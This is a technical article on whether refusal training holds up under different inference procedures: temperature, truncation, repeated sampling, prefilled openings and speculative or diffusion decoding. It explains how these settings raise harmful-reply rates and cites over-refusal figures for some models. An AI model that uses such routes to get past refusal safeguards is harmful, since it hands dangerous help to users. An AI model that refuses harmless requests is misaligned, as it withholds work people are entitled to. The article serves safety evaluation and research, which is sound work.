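# Does safety fine-tuning generalize when the inference procedure differs from training?

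## Refusal training and inference procedures

A large language model learns to write by predicting text, some of which is harmful. After this pretraining, safety fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful content. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that determine the model's predictions. Generating a reply also requires choosing an inference procedure, the rule that turns the model's token probabilities into finished text. This rule specifies the order in which to generate tokens, how to sample them, and whether to check or revise them afterwards.

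The same weights can be run with many inference procedures. A provider may sample more randomly for a fiction tool, add a small helper model to cut waiting time, or have the model fill a gap in a source file. Safety fine-tuning usually trains the model on replies written from left to right. If only the inference procedure changes, does the rate of harmful replies stay the same?

### From probabilities to a reply

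A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and a partial reply (the reply as it stands so far), the model computes a score $z(v)$ for every token $v$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

In left-to-right generation the partial reply is simply everything before position $t$, written $y_{<t}$. The procedure picks a token, appends it and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end token. The probability of a whole reply is then the product of the steps:

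$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

These formulas leave open how to pick the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Plain sampling draws at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *Saffron-1* (2025), a paper on spending more computation at inference to make models safer, has a notation that keeps the two ingredients apart: a decoding algorithm $\mathcal{D}$ takes a model $\pi$ and a prompt $x$ and defines a distribution over replies, $y \sim \mathcal{D}(\pi, x)$. The harmful-reply rate on a set of harmful prompts therefore depends on both:

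$$H(\pi, \mathcal{D}) = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \Pr_{y \sim \mathcal{D}(\pi, x)}[\,y \text{ is harmful}\,]$$

The question is whether $H(\pi, \mathcal{D}) = H(\pi, \mathcal{D}')$ for a second procedure $\mathcal{D}'$. In *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, Kadadekar (2026) asks this about speculative decoding, a way of speeding models up. Kadadekar starts from earlier findings that further fine-tuning easily erodes refusal, and concludes from them that "safety alignment is not a free property of the weights".

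Changing the decoding procedure can change the rate of harmful replies, $H$, even when the weights stay the same. Suppose that on some harmful prompt the model gives probability 0.9 to a refusing first token and 0.1 to a complying one. Suppose also that there is no recovery, meaning that a reply never returns to refusal once it has started to comply, and that a reply that starts by refusing never switches to complying. Then $H$ is 10% under plain sampling and zero under greedy decoding, which always picks the refusing token.

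The example is simplified. Many different tokens can open a refusal, and a token such as "I" can open either sort of reply, so the 0.9 is best read as the total for all refusing openings. Real models do have such hidden probability. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked the total probability of a fixed set of refusals while they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. In the early and middle stages, that total reached about 10% even on an ordinary, harmless prompt. Greedy decoding would show no refusals as long as some helpful answer stayed more probable.

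### What refusal training changes

The simplest form of safety fine-tuning is supervised. Developers collect harmful prompts, pair each with a safe refusal, mix the pairs into a larger set of ordinary instructions and answers, and train the model to imitate the lot. The loss is the usual one for next-token prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

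Each step of training raises the probability of the next token in the example reply, given the prompt and the *example's own* earlier tokens. In Lu and colleagues' runs, only 1,000 refusals mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples were enough to bring the refusal rate on harmful prompts above 90% for two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

So few examples are enough because training on one prompt also shifts the model's predictions on other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similar their gradients are, and harmful prompts have very similar gradients. Harmless prompts that contain alarming words also have gradients close to those of harmful prompts, and the same runs produced refusal rates above 20% on them.

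Preference-based methods work from comparisons instead. In direct preference optimization, a common variant, each training item holds a prompt, a preferred reply $y^+$ (for safety, a refusal) and a rejected one $y^-$ (an unsafe answer), and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

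where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ sets how strongly to hold the new model near the old one. Both replies enter as complete texts, read left to right. The rejected reply does take the model through harmful partial replies, but there the loss only pushes the next harmful token down. It contains no example of what to write in its place.

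In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the other main variant, the model writes its own replies and a reward model trained on human judgements scores them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) explains why practising on its own partial replies mostly does not solve the problem. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so training has almost no harmful continuations to penalise. At the invented model's 0.1, a tenth of the practice replies would still begin by complying, but at 0.001 only one in a thousand would.

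Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared supervised training, supervised training on worked safety reasoning, and a preference method across three model families. They found that the training method changes how the network computes a refusal, separately from any effect of the data. A result about one fine-tuned model may therefore not hold for another that refuses just as often.

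The methods all use refusals with a similar structure. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that 1,922 of the 2,163 replies in the public Safety-Tuned LLaMAs dataset begin with a stock refusal and then give a reason. Released models follow the same pattern. On a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. The pattern arises because people asked to write an example refusal refuse from the start, rather than partway through a harmful answer.

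Models can learn to refuse without the convention of putting the refusal first, though. Kim and Kim fine-tuned several base models on the same safety examples with the refusal sentence in different places, or with only the reason for refusing. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2% of one set of plainly harmful prompts whether the refusal came first, last or not at all. Its compliance with harmless prompts that merely look risky was 39% with the refusal first, 60% with it last and 71% with the reason alone. They used only greedy decoding, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on reasons alone would also make refusals more robust to a change in inference procedure.

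### Three kinds of change

Some inference procedures do not change the distribution of finished replies. The standard example is speculative decoding with exact verification, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the large target model accepts or rejects them under a rule that provably reproduces the target's own distribution. If the target gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, they are sampled with those probabilities even when the draft model is unsafe. Because the proof already shows that the target's refusal rate is preserved, an experiment mainly tests the software and its rounding errors.

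Other procedures change how often each token is chosen, while the model's predictions from any given partial reply stay the same. Greedy decoding turns probabilities of 0.9 for a refusing token and 0.1 for a complying token into 1 and 0. A higher sampling temperature flattens the probabilities, so the complying token is chosen more often. For the first token, anyone who knows the model's probabilities can calculate the effect without knowing how the model was trained.

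Other procedures need predictions from partial replies that the safety data never contained. A user or program may have already written the opening of the reply. A code editor may supply the text on both sides of a gap. A masked diffusion model, which starts from a fully masked reply and fills in tokens in any order, may have to predict the first word when the tenth is already in place. In these cases, the 0.9 in the example is of little use, because the procedure never queries the model at the point where that number applies. The relevant probability is that of refusing given the partial reply, and refusal training may barely have changed it.

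How much a change of inference procedure affects refusal depends on how well safety training covered the kinds of partial reply that the procedure produces. Lu and colleagues' account of fine-tuning suggests why. In their account, the effective input for the token at position $t$ is the prompt plus all the reply tokens before it, though they study only the first token to keep the calculation manageable. If the account also holds for later tokens, a model trained to refuse after certain partial replies should also refuse after others it treats as similar, and less often after those it treats as different. This is a conjecture based on their analysis, and they did not measure it.

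These kinds of change can occur together. A higher sampling temperature only changes the probabilities of the first choice, but each time the sampler takes the 0.1 branch, the model must continue from a complying opening, which refusal data rarely includes. This is a form of exposure bias, the mismatch that arises when a model trains on partial texts from data but must continue partial texts it generated itself. A procedure can therefore both reach bad partial replies more often and leave the model to continue from them, where it is less likely to refuse.

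### Scoring safety

The usual safety measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that yield an unsafe reply. Researchers use this term even when the prompts are plain harmful requests that don't try to trick the model. The refusal rate is the share of replies that decline, often identified by searching for stock phrases. The two rates need not add up to 100% on harmful prompts, because a model can give a harmless reply without refusing.

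Any such score depends on the inference procedure used to produce it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) judges one greedy reply per prompt. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also judges one reply per prompt, but samples it at a temperature between 0.6 and 1.0, following each model's recommended settings where these exist. On a hundred prompts where a model behaves like the invented one, sampling at temperature 1.0 with no truncation would produce about ten unsafe replies, while greedy decoding would produce none.

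Measured attack success also depends on the evaluator. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that deliberately test models for harmful output. Sixty-six of them report an attack success rate, and only five develop their own definition of harm. The team then ran eight common automatic evaluators on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models under one attack. The evaluators reported success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put the two models at 4.2% and 5.0%. The evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Some of the variation reflects legitimate disagreement over what counts as success. A refusal-phrase search counts every reply without a refusal phrase, while stricter evaluators require output that could do some damage.

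*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is harsher on automatic judges. It tested them against 6,642 human-verified labels and found that they often fall to near chance when the attack, the model or the topic shifts. The annotators labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, so this result describes contested cases rather than ordinary refusals. In Wan and colleagues' sample, all eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies. But the other 112 included 39 of the 48 replies that the annotator considered real successes, so the judges are least reliable on the group that contains most of the harmful replies.

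A judge's mistakes distort a comparison of inference procedures mainly when they differ between the procedures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* documents one such case, in which an attack samples many replies and keeps the one the judge scores as most harmful, so it selects for false positives as well as real harm. Garbled or truncated text could plausibly cause similar trouble. Differences of two or three points between papers that use different judges are not worth interpreting. A sounder design uses one judge to score replies to the same prompts under both procedures and has people check a sample from each.

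Scoring replies for harm, even perfectly, does not detect over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Neuwinger and colleagues found that attacks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, succeeded at most 0.5% of the time with their plain and translated prompts, but the model also refused 32% of the harmless prompts in one test set and 45% in another. Human raters disputed about a third of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true over-refusal rates may be lower. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), refusal training on political prompts cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe-reply rate from 0.26 to 0.001, but its over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 0.02 to 0.74.

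Some developers combine the two concerns into one score. For one of its benchmarks, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family, averages resistance to harmful prompts with compliance on benign ones, so a model that refuses everything gets 50%. This keeps a model from scoring well through blanket refusal, but the average can hide the effect of a procedure that makes a model more likely to comply with both harmful and benign prompts.

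A model that outputs nothing gives no harmful help, so most judges will call it safe. Yang and colleagues labelled three empty replies among 37,660 as safe for this reason, but noted that the label does not make an empty reply helpful or desirable. Three replies are too few to affect the results, but some defences produce empty replies on purpose. In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) train masked diffusion models to put an end-of-text token wherever harmful content would go, so a successful defence may produce an empty reply. They also report ordinary capability scores and no false refusals on XSTest, which is the evidence needed to distinguish a selective defence from a broken model.

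A refusal-phrase search would count an empty reply as a successful attack because it contains no refusal, while another judge may score the same reply as safe. A new inference procedure that sometimes stops early or produces nonsense will therefore raise or lower the measured attack success rate, depending on the judge. Counting how many harmless prompts get a usable answer under the same procedure exposes the problem.

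## Exposure bias and its predictions for refusal

Supervised refusal training always has the model predict the next token from the earlier tokens of the example reply, even where the model would have written something different. This is called teacher forcing, and it causes exposure bias. At inference the model continues its own text, and its predictions may get worse once that text is unlike anything in the training data.

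The theory comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's recorded actions. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, matched its terms to language models. The partial text is the state, the next token is the action, and whoever wrote the training text is the expert. Teacher forcing is then behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, which trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each state the expert visited. For refusal, the expert is whoever wrote the example refusals, and the mistakes that matter are tokens that move the reply towards harmful help.

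### How errors compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of behaviour cloning's errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the learner disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). Write $J$ for the expected total cost over $T$ steps. Then

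$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

An error rate of $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps might seem to give a total of $T\varepsilon$. The following argument assumes an expert who always takes the same action in the same state.

1. Before its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert visits. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon_t$, the learner's error rate on the expert's states at that step.
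2. After the mistake, the learner may be in a state that the expert never visits. Its training error gives no information about what it does there, so the proof assumes the worst: a cost of 1 at this step and at every later one, which makes $T-t+1$ in all.
3. Adding up over the possible times of the first mistake gives at most $\sum_t \varepsilon_t (T-t+1)$. Each bracket is at most $T$ and the $\varepsilon_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the sum is at most $T^2\varepsilon$.

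The result depends on the second step, whether the model returns to the kind of text that training covered after leaving it. Suppose a reply has 500 tokens and a 0.001 chance per token of leaving. If the model never returns, the chance that it is outside at token $t$ is $1-0.999^t$, which adds up to an average of about 107 tokens outside per reply. About 39% of replies leave at some point, and those that do tend to stay outside for a long time. If the model instead returns within 5 tokens, there are about 0.5 departures per reply and only about 2.5 tokens fall outside. Doubling the length to 1,000 tokens more than triples the average number of tokens outside, to about 368, if the model never returns, but only doubles it, to about 5, if the model returns within 5 tokens.

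The worst case can happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. Given the correct previous item, it errs with probability $\varepsilon$. When it has to use its own previous output, it makes

$$\frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{T+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}$$

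mistakes on average. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 500$ that comes to about 92, against half a mistake with the correct history.

### Training on the learner's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The learner first trains on the expert's recorded demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the learner trains again on all the data collected so far. After enough rounds, the data include the states that the learner's mistakes lead to.

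This changes the bound. Let $\varepsilon$ now be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. To compare a run by the learner with a run by the expert, imagine a series of hybrid runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert for the rest. Two neighbouring hybrids differ in a single action, taken in a state that the learner reached. Their costs differ only if the learner and the expert disagree there, which happens with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and then by at most $u$. There are $T$ such differences between the all-expert run and the all-learner run, so

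$$J(\text{learner}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound is linear in $T$. If the expert cannot recover, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. DAgger therefore needs both training data from the learner's own states and a task in which recovery is possible.

Refusal seems to meet the second condition, because a model can stop and decline at any token. But the condition holds only until the reply has given the dangerous instructions, since a later refusal does not take them back. A model that recovers after 5 tokens will usually have done no harm, but by 300 tokens it may have answered the whole question.

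### Do language models accumulate errors?

Arora and colleagues tested the theory on the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Nobody has access to the true distribution of human text, so a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles stood in for the expert. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of 20,000 passages and let it continue to a length of up to 512. At each step they measured how far its next-token probabilities were from the expert's. On human-written text, the average of this distance is the per-step error $\varepsilon$. On the model's own text, it adds up to an accumulated error $A(l)$ by length $l$. The part due to exposure bias is the excess over what $\varepsilon$ alone would produce:

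$$\text{excess} = \frac{A(l) - l\varepsilon}{l\varepsilon}$$

The accumulated error grew faster than linearly with length, and they describe the growth as near-quadratic. The excess was 61% under greedy decoding and 70% under beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and looks for the most probable one. Plain sampling gave 39%, and sampling at temperature 1.2 gave 25%. The weights didn't change, and $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the decoding method, so these differences come from the inference procedure alone. More random decoding produced less drift, probably because greedy decoding tends to get stuck repeating itself.

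GPT-2's errors did compound, but these numbers are far below the worst case. At a length of about 500, an error of $T^2\varepsilon$ would be about 500 times $T\varepsilon$, while the measured totals are 1.25 to 1.7 times $T\varepsilon$. The comparison is rough because the bound assumes a cost of at most 1 per step, and this distance has no such cap. The stand-in expert is also a language model, so its predictions of what should follow a badly repetitive passage are extrapolations.

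The experiment also shows why perplexity, the standard quality score for language models, misses the effect. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each next token of held-out human text. The context is always human-written, so perplexity measures only $\varepsilon$. In Arora and colleagues' data, its logarithm correlated at 0.9997 with the per-step error, but at 0.40 with the accumulated error per token. Loss on held-out example refusals has the same limitation, because it measures how well the model continues a refusal that has already begun.

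Researchers who train small models to imitate large ones still use this kind of measurement. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of the excess-error formula. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) studies a model that handles images and text, and finds that the gap between errors on reference text and errors on the model's own text widens with length.

### The case against

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, looked for the same effect and found very little. They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue openings written by people and openings written by the model. If errors compound, the human openings should give better continuations, and the advantage should grow with the length of the opening. The advantage was about 1% on standard text-quality measures and did not grow between 20 and 60 tokens. Crowd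 workers' quality ratings for the two kinds of continuation differed by only 0.02 out of 5 at both lengths (3.74 against 3.72 after 20 tokens, and 3.61 against 3.59 after 60).

Badly damaged openings did make the model's text worse. Shuffling the words of a human opening lowered quality by between 6% and 10% on one of the measures. But the effect shrank as the model wrote more. He and colleagues call this self-recovery and suggest that it counteracts exposure bias.

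The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because He and colleagues mostly used plain sampling, which drifted less than greedy decoding in the GPT-2 experiment, and their openings were at most about 100 tokens long. They also acknowledge that a model that ignored its context altogether would pass their test. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) found that errors do propagate in machine translation. Supplying the correct earlier words at inference improved the second half of English-to-Chinese translations by 2.64 points on the standard accuracy score, and the first half by 1.70. But the left half of the sentence was more accurate even in models that wrote from right to left, so much of the decline in accuracy along a sentence has to do with the language rather than accumulated mistakes.

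Self-recovery probably doesn't help with refusal, though. A model trained on Wikipedia recovers from a scrambled opening by returning to the text that usually follows in Wikipedia. After an opening that agrees to a harmful request, the usual continuation is the rest of the answer. The same tendency could therefore lead a model to complete a harmful reply fluently. None of these experiments involved refusals, so this is an inference from how the recovery works.

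Newer models still depend heavily on what they have already written. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) replaced a wrong fact that a model had stated and let the model continue. Across 106 answers, the share with at least one later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Whether the replacement was true made no detectable difference, so the experiment shows that the model depends on earlier text, but not that one false statement causes another.

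Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, argues that exposure bias is an ordinary failure to generalize, judged by some measure other than likelihood that people usually leave unstated. Maximum-likelihood training conditions on the true earlier words because the chain rule splits the probability of a text into a product of next-token probabilities. A model that learned all those probabilities exactly would reproduce the distribution of the data, so there would be no gap between the partial texts it generates and those it was trained on. On this view, the proposed cures, such as mixing the model's own predictions into its training contexts, are forms of regularization.

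Schmidt seems right about text that the model samples for itself. For refusal, the missing measure is also easy to state: it is harmfulness. But maximum likelihood doesn't constrain what a model does after a partial reply that has zero probability in the data. Two models can assign identical, perfect probabilities to every reply in a set of refusals, and so have the same training loss. Neither will ever open by complying, so they behave identically under plain sampling. But if someone else writes a complying opening for them, one may decline while the other carries on.

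### Why length need not matter

Fourteen years after the quadratic bound, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it depends on how one measures training error. The classical analysis counts the steps at which the learner disagrees with the expert. Language models minimize the logarithmic loss instead, and doing so over $n$ example runs amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution of whole runs. For an expert who never varies, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

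$$J(\text{expert}) - J(\text{learner}) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is now expected reward instead of cost, $R$ is the largest total reward of a run and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner could represent. $T$ does not appear.

The errors don't compound here because the bound depends on whether the learner and expert disagree anywhere in a run, not on how often. They are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance of some disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control. The proof can therefore move from the expert's states to the learner's without loosening the bound. A run with a disagreement loses at most $R$. For refusal, a judge gives one verdict per reply, so $R$ is 1, and long replies should be no more dangerous than short ones if the model has learned to refuse well enough. Example refusals vary in their wording, which slows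 the improvement from $1/n$ to $1/\sqrt{n}$ but does not make the bound depend on $T$.

The result requires that the learner can represent the expert's behaviour and that it shares its parameters across steps, as a transformer does. In Foster and colleagues' experiments, the length of the run made little difference for a simulated walker and an Atari game. It did matter in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings needing a more complex network. The bound also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a review, points out that neural networks cannot guarantee this and that there is no known study of how the shortfall affects performance.

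When the conditions fail, the dependence on length can return. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that cannot represent the expert exactly. The learner's squared distance from the expert, measured over whole texts, can then be of order $T$ times that of the best model available to it. They prove that this problem affects any objective that sums token-by-token losses, including the objectives of online methods like DAgger.

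Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider an expert who sometimes errs. Once the error rate per step exceeds roughly $1/T$ (0.2% for a 500-token reply), the number of examples needed to learn from a fixed record can grow exponentially with $T$. The number grows only polynomially if the learner can instead query the same noisy expert in states the learner itself reaches. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, find that querying the expert can also let a small network match the expert's results without being able to represent its exact behaviour.

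The work since 2010 shows that errors can accumulate as fast as the quadratic bound allows, but need not. Whether they accumulate depends on the quality of the data and the capacity of the model, both of which safety teams can influence. But the length-free guarantee assumes that the learner samples its own replies in the ordinary way, on prompts like those in training, and changing the inference procedure breaks that assumption.

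### Coverage

Ordinary sampling provides very little information about rare partial replies. Suppose 0.1% of a model's sampled replies to some prompt are harmful. An opening that appears in 10% of the samples can lead to harm at most 1% of the time, because otherwise the total would exceed 0.1%. An opening that appears in 0.05% of the samples could lead to harm every time. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{harmful} \mid \text{opening}) \le \frac{\Pr(\text{harmful})}{\Pr(\text{opening})}$$

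and the bound is empty for any opening rarer than the harm itself. Those are the openings that a different procedure might produce all the time.

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own samples, much as DAgger does, but it has no expert to supply a better action, and harmful openings soon disappear from its samples, as Qi and colleagues explained. Those samples also come from only one sampling procedure. Sriraman and colleagues conclude from their analysis that a student model should generate its training texts as it will after deployment, for instance greedily, and note that the usual methods do not distinguish between generation procedures. In their tests on modular addition and school mathematics, a training loss that matched the deployment procedure beat the standard one when the expert was noisy. A provider that serves one set of weights under several procedures would have several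 distributions of partial replies to train on.

Some partial replies come from sources other than the model's own sampling. They include openings that a user wrote, the text around a gap in a code file, draft-model tokens that a lenient check accepts, and the result of an earlier pass in a revision procedure. These are cases of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the right response to each input stays the same. For example, the model should still decline a harmful request, whoever wrote the first ten tokens of the reply. Exposure bias is the special case of covariate shift in which the new inputs are the model's own output.

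What matters in all these cases is how well safety training covered the partial replies, or coverage for short. As a simplification, divide partial replies into covered and uncovered ones. Let $q$ be the share of replies that pass through an uncovered one, $b$ the harmful rate among those, and $a$ the harmful rate among the rest. Then

$$H = (1-q)\,a + q\,b$$

With $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.6$, a procedure that reaches uncovered partial replies once in a thousand times has a harmful rate of about 0.16%. With the same weights, a procedure that always starts from them has a rate of 60%. An evaluation that used the first procedure would hardly detect $b$.

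If the conjecture drawn from Lu and colleagues' analysis is right, training coverage is a matter of degree. Masked diffusion models train on randomly masked texts, which contain all kinds of gaps, but not in the proportions that the models' decoding order produces.

Pretraining covers far more situations than safety training, so a situation that safety training leaves uncovered may still be familiar to the model. A response that opens with compliance is familiar from pretraining, so the model is likely to continue it competently, and the expected failure is fluent, useful, harmful text. This differs from the driving example, where a car that has drifted off the road may do anything because its learner has never seen that situation.

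### Predictions

We can predict how an inference procedure should affect refusal by asking whether it changes the probabilities of finished replies, whether it reaches partial replies that safety training did not cover, and whether it can lose an early refusal or undo an early compliance.

1. If a procedure leaves the probability of every finished reply unchanged, the attack success rate stays the same, however unsafe any helper model may be. Measured differences should be no larger than sampling noise and the rounding gaps between training and serving software can explain.

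2. If a procedure only changes how often the model picks each token, refusal changes by about as much as the model's probabilities for the first few tokens imply. The effect is small where refusing openings have nearly all the probability and large on borderline prompts.

3. If a procedure lets in tokens that another model proposed and the target model would not have chosen, the attack success rate moves towards that of the other model as the check gets looser.

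4. If a procedure starts from uncovered partial replies, or regularly passes through them, refusal falls by much more than the first-token probabilities imply. The ordinary refusal rate is then a poor guide to the size of the fall, and two models with the same ordinary score can differ widely. Models that refused just as reliably from such partial replies, without any training on them, would count against the coverage account.

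5. Safety training on the kind of partial reply that a procedure produces restores refusal under that procedure. Recovery training, which teaches a model to return to refusal after a harmful opening, is one example. The benefit extends to similar partial replies and fades for dissimilar ones.

6. If tokens stay in place once written, the earliest ones have the most influence. The more complying text is already there, the less often the model refuses, and the less a late refusal is worth.

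7. If later steps can replace earlier tokens, safety can move in either direction. Suppose each pass turns a refusal into compliance with probability $c$ and compliance into a refusal with probability $r$. After many passes the share of complying replies approaches $c/(c+r)$, wherever it began. With $c = 0.02$ and $r = 0.2$ that is about 9%, which is worse for a model that started at 1% and better for one that started at 50%.

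## Temperature, truncation and repeated sampling

Sampling settings leave the model's scores alone and change only how the software picks a token from them.

### The settings

Temperature, written $\tau$, divides every score before the softmax:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)/\tau}} = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

Sampling at temperature $\tau$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/\tau$. In the running example, the refusing token has probability 0.9 and the complying token 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. At temperature 2 the ratio falls to 3 to 1, so the complying token has probability 0.25. At temperature 0.5 the ratio rises to 81 to 1, and the complying token's probability falls to about 0.012. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which never picks the complying token.

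Truncation settings remove unlikely tokens. Each one defines a set $S$ of tokens to keep, and the software divides their probabilities by the set's total so that they add up to 1 again. The three common rules are:

- Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
- Top-p ranks the tokens $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ from most to least probable and keeps the first $m$, where $m$ is the smallest number for which $\sum_{i \le m} p(v_i) \ge p$.
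- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction $c$ of the top token's: $S = \{v : p(v) \ge c \cdot \max_u p(u)\}$.

In the example, top-k removes the complying token only when $k$ is 1. Top-p removes it at 0.9 and keeps it at 0.95. Min-p removes it when $c$ is above 1/9. With only two tokens, truncation either removes the complying token or leaves its probability at 0.1. The result also depends on whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. At temperature 2 the refusing token's probability falls to 0.75, so a top-p of 0.9 applied afterwards keeps both tokens, while the same top-p applied first would have removed the complying one.

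However, the 0.9 and 0.1 are totals over many possible openings, and temperature acts on individual tokens. If one refusing token has probability 0.9 and ten complying tokens have 0.01 each, temperature 2 raises the complying total from 10% to 51%, compared with 25% if a single complying token had the full 0.1. If nine refusing tokens and one complying token have 0.1 each, temperature changes nothing. Predicting the effect therefore requires the full list of token probabilities.

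### Repeated sampling

If each reply to a prompt complies with probability $h$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ replies complies is

$$1 - (1-h)^n$$

For the two-token example, still assuming that the first token settles the whole reply, this gives:

| Setting | One reply complies | At least one of ten complies |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
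| Temperature 1 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The formula fails when replies are not independent. Greedy decoding, or sampling with a fixed random seed, should return the same reply every time, so asking again doesn't help. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) tries to predict how many samples a prompt needs before an unsafe reply appears. It notes that a regenerated reply in ChatGPT may depend on the earlier ones. A user who rewords the request after each refusal is also sampling from a different distribution each time.

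The formula also needs $h$ for each prompt, and an average over prompts can mislead. If a tenth of prompts always get a complying reply and the rest never do, the average is 0.1, but ten samples per prompt still produce compliance on only 10% of prompts. Real models fall between this extreme and equal risk on every prompt. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and sampled five replies to each of 60 harmful requests. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, 47.7% of replies were safe. All five replies were safe for 18.3% of requests, compared with the 2.5% expected if every request had carried the same risk.

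With enough samples, even models that almost never fail a standard test produce harmful replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 plainly harmful requests, first with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times each at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests under greedy decoding and at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them over 10,000 samples. The share for Olmo-3-7B rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples but less safe beyond about 1,000, so the ranking of two models can depend on the number of samples.

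An automatic judge scored these replies, and its false alarms add up over repeated samples just as harmful replies do. A judge that wrongly flags one safe reply in 10,000 would mark about 63% of requests as failures even if every reply were safe. The Olmo result suggests that the judge was more accurate than that. If its false alarms were spread evenly over the requests, their rate on Olmo's replies was at most about 2 in 100,000, which could explain failures on 18% of requests but not on 74%. This check is only partial, because a judge can be less accurate on one model's replies than on another's.

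Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar pattern with far fewer samples. Llama 2 7B gave no harmful replies when asked each of 50 harmful requests once. They then sampled 100 replies to each request at temperature 0.8, the default in the popular program Ollama, with a top-k of 40 and a top-p of 0.9. A model-based judge found at least one harmful reply for 50% of the requests, so ordinary truncation had not removed the harmful replies. Searching for refusal phrases instead gave a success rate of 100%, but some of the replies were incoherent or off topic.

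### Temperature and refusal rates

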